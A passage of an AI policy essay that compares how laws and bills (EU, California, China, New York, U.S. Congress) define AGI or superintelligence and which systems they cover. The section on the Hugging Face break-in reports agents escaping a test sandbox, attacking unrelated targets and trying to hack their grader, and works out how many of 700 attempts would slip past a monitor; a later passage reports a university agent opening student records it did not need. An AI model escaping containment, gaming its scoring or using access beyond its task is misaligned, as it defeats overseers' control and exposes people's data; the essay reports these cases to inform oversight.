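California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice if a "reasonable person" would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law excludes bots used only for customer service and does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. The test could be difficult to apply, because GPT-4.5 passed for human far more often when it had a persona. Whether a reasonable person would be misled may therefore depend on a few lines of instructions.

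The European and Californian rules also treat doubtful cases differently. If a chatbot has a human name and a cartoon robot for a picture, some users may be unsure whether it is a person. The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI, while California requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human.

People can become attached to a companion even when they know it is artificial, so California also requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in crisis to a helpline. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* adds that people injured by a violation can sue.

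China's rules focus on attachment more directly. Singer and Sheehan (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, say the December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft covered services offered to the public that were designed to mimic human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication. Five government departments issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that providers must assess a service's safety and file a report before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

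The proposed U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (S.3495), which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito introduced on 16 December 2025, would ban the use of AI to replicate anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud. Senator Capito's office says it would also write into law the Federal Trade Commission's existing ban on impersonating businesses and government officials. The bill's findings put 2024 losses from phone and text scams, including those that didn't involve AI, at more than $1.4 billion. According to Mobile ID World's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Takes Aim at AI Voice Cloning and Deepfake Fraud*, the bill has no criminal penalties.

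| Rule | What it applies to | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact with people | Make sure people know it is AI, unless obvious | Mostly applicable since 2 August 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Human-like interactive services | Assess safety and report to the authorities | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Give notice if users would be misled; have a self-harm protocol | Enacted in 2025 |
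| S.3495 | AI replicas of a person's image or voice | Do not use them to defraud | Introduced in December 2025 |

These requirements regulate imitation directly, so none of them needs a definition of AGI. A company that sold the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as a companion would have to tell Californians that the chatbot was not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. The four requirements would not cover a system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but never talked to the public or copied anyone's voice.

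The rules offer little help with the human simulator, because the vault's owners already know they are dealing with an AI. They need to find out whether the answer "the diamond is safe" reflects what the system knows or only what they would have concluded from the video.

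## Whether the case for government oversight depends on the definition

Rules that make chatbots identify themselves can work without a definition of AGI. Calls to slow or ban AI development are different, because they usually start from the claim that AI will become much smarter than people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People could not reliably check or stop a system that was better than them at everything.
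2. The harm could be irreversible.
3. Developers who compete with each other will not hold back on their own.
4. Governments must therefore act before such a system exists.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, which is that government action would make things better. Some critics mainly attack that.

Most of the argument for government oversight still works if the definition requires less than being smarter than humans "at everything". The table covers two weaker definitions, one based on "most economically valuable work", as in OpenAI's charter, and the other on a single dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen.

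| Claim | Better at everything | Better at most economic work | Better at one dangerous thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could not reliably check or stop it | Probably true | Partly true, because people would depend on it | True within that field |
| The harm could be irreversible | True | Less likely | True of pandemics, less so of most cyberattacks |
| Competitors will not hold back alone | Mostly true | Mostly true, with the most money at stake | Weaker, because one ability is cheaper to withhold |
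| Governments must act first | True, but hard to time | True, though it may be late already | True, and tests can help with timing |

### What supporters of limits are asking for

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the first half of the two-part definition and does not include the second half, simulating a human. "All humans" makes the comparison group clear, and "essentially all" allows a few weaknesses. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable.

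Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should manage, which includes the powerful general systems that already exist. His argument therefore depends on a definition, but one that gives as much weight to what a system does unsupervised as to its intelligence.

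The case for oversight made by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, barely depends on how AGI is defined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that they do. He outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), VandeHei and Allen report that it would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful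 AI first.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible choice because it tests the first claim of the argument directly, and nobody has to decide whether the model is smarter than humans in every respect.

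In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems fair for now. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A more demanding definition can also protect ordinary AI from regulation, because the rules then apply to fewer developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier post in which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar".

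### Whether people could check or stop the system

A system that is better than people at everything can hide mistakes better than people can find them, and break into computers better than people can secure them. If it can also simulate its reviewers, it may learn to give them answers they would believe. Altman and Brockman go further, warning in a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen that even if AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

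But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not find the factors of 8,633 can confirm with a calculator that 89 × 97 is right. People also decide what a system can connect to, and they can test copies of it or use other AI systems to watch it. These advantages are smaller when nobody can easily verify the result, as with a ten-year plan for a company. So the claim is probably true of a system better than people at everything, but it does not follow from the definition alone.

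A system that did most economic work might be impossible to stop, even if it couldn't outwit anyone, because people had come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital hands its drug orders, staff rotas and billing to an AI system and dismisses the people who used to do that work. A year later, an auditor finds a serious fault. The managers can switch the system off, but nobody is left who knows how to order the drugs.

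The case for government oversight holds for a system with one dangerous ability, but only in the field of that ability. A program that finds security holes faster than defenders can repair them is hard to contain, even if it can't translate a letter or bargain over a price.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

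There was no agreement that these agents were AGI, and they didn't need to be. They needed skill at hacking, a way to communicate, and large numbers. Numbers alone make supervision difficult. If a monitor catches 99.5% of attempted break-ins and 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the probability that it catches them all is:

$$0.995^{700} \approx 0.03$$

Three or four attempts would get through on average. Agents that told each other which attempts had failed would probably do better than that.

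The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of systems that fall well short of the two-part definition, but much weaker evidence that people can't regain control. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training the following month, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause shows that OpenAI's staff could still stop what they were building.

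The agents' skill was only part of the problem. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's own staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before outsiders learned of the break-in. Anthropic later discovered similar incidents involving its own systems. Missing warnings or failing to act on them is an ordinary management failure, of a kind that inspectors in other industries deal with all the time.

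Amodei is more worried about future swarms. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that agents will become more capable while still behaving about as badly, which may not happen, since developers now have a strong reason to fix the behaviour. But the forecast doesn't assume that the swarm would be AGI.

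### Whether the harm could be irreversible

Irreversible harm matters because people usually make technology safe by trial and error. Engineers study a plane crash and change the design. They couldn't do this after an accident that killed everyone or left a machine permanently in charge. Ahead of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, a UN science report warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

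Even a slight chance can justify a delay. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which a delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it happens, and $C$ the cost of the delay. On a simple calculation of expected costs, the delay is worthwhile if:

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

If a delay costs $1 trillion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The system's intelligence matters to this calculation only if it changes one of the two costs or how much the delay lowers the probability.

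A system better than people at everything would make $L$ very large, because it could prevent people from undoing what it had done. A system that did most economic work could cause mass unemployment or leave people dependent on its owner. Societies could probably recover, though it might take decades. A single ability can be enough to cause the worst outcomes. A pathogen that killed a billion people would do irreversible harm even if the program that designed it could do nothing else.

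Nobody has a good estimate of $\Delta p$, though, and anyone can assume an $L$ large enough to justify almost any restriction. Delaying AI could also do irreversible harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

### Whether developers would hold back without a law

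Some developers have held back alone, so the claim that they will not is false if taken literally. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September.

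The better version of the claim is that they won't hold back for long enough. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

An invented example shows why a company might sincerely ask for a law instead of just slowing down. Two laboratories each decide whether to wait or rush. The numbers are one laboratory's profits, and the other faces the same choice.

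| | The other waits | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory waits | 10 | 2 |
| This laboratory rushes | 15 | 5 |

Each laboratory earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn 5, although both would earn 10 if they waited. With a fine of 6 for rushing, a laboratory that rushes earns 9 if the other waits and loses 1 if the other also rushes, so each does better by waiting. Both then earn 10 instead of 5, and neither pays the fine.

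Real laboratories also care about safety and can talk to each other, but Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A competitor in another country might also ignore the fine, which is why Aguirre thinks governments would have to stop companies and reach agreements with each other.

The example works with any product that rewards whoever builds it first. If AI could do most economic work, the reward would be enormous. The pressure is weaker for a single dangerous ability, because a company can often withhold it and still sell everything else, much as OpenAI did with Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities.

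### When governments would have to act

Legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

However, acting too early can be a waste. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be far more useful now, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

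The definition matters most if a government uses it to decide when to act. A government that plans to act just before a system becomes smarter than humans in every respect may wait too long, because a machine could surpass every expert at hacking, virology and persuasion and still be worse than humans at some other skill. Under the most lenient definitions, AGI arrived years ago, so it is already too late to act before it. Testing for a single dangerous ability gives a more useful warning, because evaluators can repeat the tests and watch the scores rise.

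### The objection that AGI is an empty term

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that AGI has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive. They think its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. They cite OpenAI's charter, the profit threshold in its reported agreement with Microsoft, and Mark Zuckerberg's statement that he had no short definition. In their view, the term inspires awe and helps companies avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money.

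Hanna and Bender also object that the promise of AGI solving climate change or homelessness gives politicians an excuse not to solve those problems themselves. They write that such promises helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

Much of this is right, and the contract with Microsoft is a good example. But the vagueness of "AGI" is a problem only for arguments that use the word. Hugging Face had intruders in its systems, whatever anyone called them. Hanna and Bender criticise the moratorium because it would have limited regulation, so they do not reject oversight either. They advise asking what problems a speaker is "papering over", which applies to companies that promise AGI as well as to those that warn about it.

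### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were. After a method is invented, companies have to build products, and hospitals, banks and law firms have to reorganise their work around them, which usually takes decades. This gives governments time to see what goes wrong and respond.

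Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A brilliant system with no access to money, machines or passwords can do little, and people can monitor it and give it only the permissions it needs. People can also use AI tools themselves, so comparing a machine with an unaided person understates what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help society withstand failures. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models, because this would concentrate the technology in a few companies.

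The point about access is a strong objection to the claim that superior intelligence alone would make a system unstoppable. The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring, because a system might be dangerous without ever having customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a laboratory can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals to reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the break-in calls for better security and monitoring, not a theory of superintelligence. That seems right about this incident, but it is less convincing about a system that could find ways around every security measure its developers thought of. Even on this view, governments still have work to do, since Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

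### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that these would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue and 200% for a start-up with $10 million.

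Legislators could address much of this concern by exempting small developers, which would make regulatory capture less likely. But an exemption would also leave more small models unsupervised, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of government approval, and that he told the laboratories to slow down on their own. In the example of the two laboratories, following that advice would require each one to wait and risk earning 2 while its competitor earns 15.

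Liability works well when a victim can sue and the company can pay, as when an AI system prepares a bad tax return. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all if no one survives to sue. The choice between liability and prior approval therefore depends mainly on how likely irreversible harm is. Sacks appears to think it is unlikely. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

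People can distrust the companies' motives and still support regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Amodei's interest in the result is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that he is wrong about the risk.

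### Trump's use of "superintelligence"

President Trump uses "super intelligence", the strongest term in the debate, to argue against international control. He announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States would call AI by that name, and a week later he issued an executive order to rename it across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports his objection that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

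He argues that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and that America is ahead of China and must stay there. He told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who fear AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN report this referred to made no such prediction. Even if climate scientists had exaggerated, that would not be evidence about AI.

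Trump and the supporters of a ban agree that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, but they disagree about who would have that power. The country that builds it first wins the race only if it can control what it has built. Aguirre thinks AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, in which case both countries could lose. Trump's argument is more convincing for AI that stays under control but is controlled by a hostile government. Amodei also fears this outcome, which is one reason he wants to slow AI development without stopping it completely.

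The new name also erases the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI. If the word means all AI, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban even the software that sorts a post office's mail. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who proposed such a ban the day after Trump's speech, use the word for AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Casar stressed that their bill would not pause all AI systems.

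Trump accepts some safety measures. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has refused to cooperate more closely with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Casar objects to voluntary commitments, arguing that no other industry gets to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

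### Oversight without an agreed definition

People's views on the term "AGI" or "superintelligence" are a poor guide to whether they want oversight.

| Critic | View of the term or the fear behind it | View of government oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender | AGI is vague and serves companies | Criticise limits on state regulation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superior intelligence is not the same as power | Favour incident reporting; oppose limits on who may build models |
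| Sacks | The fear is becoming a panic | Prefers liability to prior approval |
| Trump | Uses "superintelligence" for all AI | Prefers a voluntary accord; rejects international control |

August, an AI auditor, proposes three rules that do not mention AGI. Developers would register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline, and independent auditors would inspect testing environments as well as finished products. She doubts that a pause will happen, because any company or country that stopped first would lose too much, but these rules would not require anyone to slow down.

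One of her examples involves a modest system, a university's AI agent that was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. August found that it had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault but didn't officially record it, because no rule required them to. Even the EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, which applies from December 2027, would not cover a case like this, because the agent did nothing further with the data. An incident register would have recorded the fault, and could also have recorded the early warnings at OpenAI.

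These rules still need a legal test for which models count as "frontier". But a mistake would do fairly little harm, since a developer that registered a harmless model would waste some time on paperwork. A mistake would be more serious under a ban, and Aguirre writes that for prohibited development "definitions should be as crisp as possible". A company that misread the definition in a ban might abandon a safe model after spending a billion dollars on it, or finish a model that the law was meant to prevent.

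## How laws and bills decide which systems are covered

A law that applies only to some AI systems needs a legal trigger, a condition that decides which systems or developers have duties. The U.S. Congress has passed a law that mentions AGI, and its members have introduced bills that define superintelligence, but none of these texts uses the two-part definition. The main rules for advanced models in California, New York and the European Union use neither term, and mostly determine coverage by the amount of computation used in training.

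### The Pentagon's planning committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and study how people could still override AI in military operations.

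The section uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, although it defines "innovation ecosystem". The omission would be a serious fault in a ban, but it does less harm here because all the duties fall on the Pentagon and no company needs to know whether its product is AGI.

The committee still has to define AGI. If the term means a system as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks, the Pentagon may already be able to buy one, and the policy will mostly concern purchasing and training. If it means a system better than people at everything, the committee is planning for a machine nobody has used, and it is much less clear how a commander would know when to override it.

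The committee may not have much time for this. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the law gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. It might therefore meet just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. *The NDAA* reports no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law does not require an announcement. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

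### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on 29 September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

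- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might get around human control.

The second condition alone is close to many definitions of AGI, but the other two exclude some very capable machines. A system that outperformed everyone at everything, but only answered questions and could not alter itself, would not count as superintelligence under this bill.

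The bill uses a compute threshold, not this definition, to decide which developers have duties. Developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department the system's code, training data and parameters. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence only affects what the department studies. For example, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

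This is a sensible division, because testing could go ahead even if nobody agreed on what superintelligence was. But the bill does not require systems to pass the tests. A developer that took part and handed over the material could release a system that had done alarmingly badly in every test, unless another law stopped it. The bill also uses "deploy" to mean giving outsiders access, so its ban on deployment would not prevent a laboratory from using an untested system internally to build the next one.

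Changing which systems are covered would be slow. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to pass another law approving it before it took effect.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it went on the day it was introduced, and records no floor debate. A summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office describes a much broader bill that includes a testing programme with the same name, also in the Department of Energy. S.2938 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

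### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar want to use a definition of superintelligence to determine what developers may build. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published that day, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be covered. The first describes a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second describes a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

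The first of these is almost the same as the definition of AGI in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. A ban worded this way would prohibit human-level AGI as well as superintelligence. Even a "Competent AGI", which only has to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, would be illegal. If Brockman was right that Astra had reached AGI, such a ban might have outlawed a product that went on sale on the day of the announcement.

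The sponsors may not have intended this. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes machines that only match it.

Accounts of the bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September are closer to the press release. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the definition covers a system that outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, similarly uses the phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability". The second definition now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

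| Text | Term defined | Margin | How many tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | AGI | Equal or exceed | A wide variety | None |
| S.2938 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | Most | Long autonomy and potential to escape control |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | A broad range | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September, as Stan describes it | Superintelligence | Exceed | Most | None |

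Replacing "match" with "exceed" makes little practical difference if the bill compares systems with typical adults. A system at the 50th percentile would be legal and one at the 51st would count as superintelligent, but no practical test could reliably tell them apart. The change would matter much more if the comparison were with the best specialists in each field. "Most" is stricter than "a broad range", but it still depends on how someone lists and counts the tasks.

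The phrase "easily be modified" also determines which setup counts when a system does much better with extra software. Adding the adapter that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 seems like an easy modification, so a regulator applying the summary's wording would probably use the higher score.

### Precursor characteristics

The argument about "match" may matter less than the bill's separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for internal use.

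The first capacity on the list is "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would ban AI that people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed characteristics. Whether current models "greatly accelerate" research is debatable. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. But Schlangen points out that the bill puts no such qualification on "automate".

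This objection is convincing if we consider only the wording. But under the September summary, the proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so the sponsors perhaps expect developers to remove them and keep the rest of the model. That might be possible for knowledge of how to make a pathogen. It would be very difficult for the ability to do AI research, which depends on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

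The reference to deception has a similar problem, at least as Roll Call describes it. Even ELIZA sometimes passed for a human. The list sets no required level of ability, so a regulator or court would have to decide how often a system must deceive people, and about what, to be covered.

This vagueness matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar's summary proposes a "corporate death penalty". Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who suspected that a new model could speed up AI research, but trained it anyway, might be at risk even if the test results were later unclear.

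The bill also has a compute threshold. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies building or selling such systems would need a charter. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

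The Senate version is numbered S.5493, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like S.2938, it will lapse on 3 January. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so a narrower bill would need new wording.

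### Compute thresholds

Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens would need about:

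$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{13}) = 4.5 \times 10^{25}$$

The result falls between the two thresholds that legislators use most. A developer can calculate it before training begins and so know in advance which rules will apply, which is not possible under any definition based on test scores.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
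| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| S.2938 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Take part in federal testing | In committee |
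| Sanders–Casar pause | 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Stop development, later obtain a charter | Introduced |

The EU threshold is more flexible than the others because it only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable or influential.

The main problem with all these thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. For example, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

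A trigger of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore miss several of the most capable models. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", so Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53 for any model above the threshold. But it could release a frontier-advancing model below the threshold without the report SB 53 requires for a new frontier model. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of the most capable models, but how many is unclear, because "under 10<sup>26</sup>" could mean 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

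Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would therefore need to inspect a developer's records rather than rely on outside estimates.

The problem gets worse each year as training becomes more efficient. If a certain level of ability now takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same ability will take about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year, which is below the Californian threshold. After three years it will take about 7.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the European one as well. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have foreseen this, because S.2938 requires the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight to account for improvements in efficiency. But the bill's own threshold would stay at 10<sup>26</sup> until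 Congress approved a change.

A legislature could lower the threshold regularly, but that would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. A few years after 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations produced a leading model, a developer with outdated methods might use the same number to train a mediocre one.

### Size and number of users

Laws can also exempt small developers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has to write and publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and the exemption partly addresses the complaint that safety rules favour established companies.

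But a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its systems are. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would have no revenue. It could train a system more capable than any on sale and stay exempt from the framework duty until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act avoided this gap by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training.

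Deciding coverage by the number of users has a similar weakness. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year within the department. The section excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. For instance, a program that plans cyberattacks for a team of 20 would not count as major, while one that helps 600 clerks book travel would.

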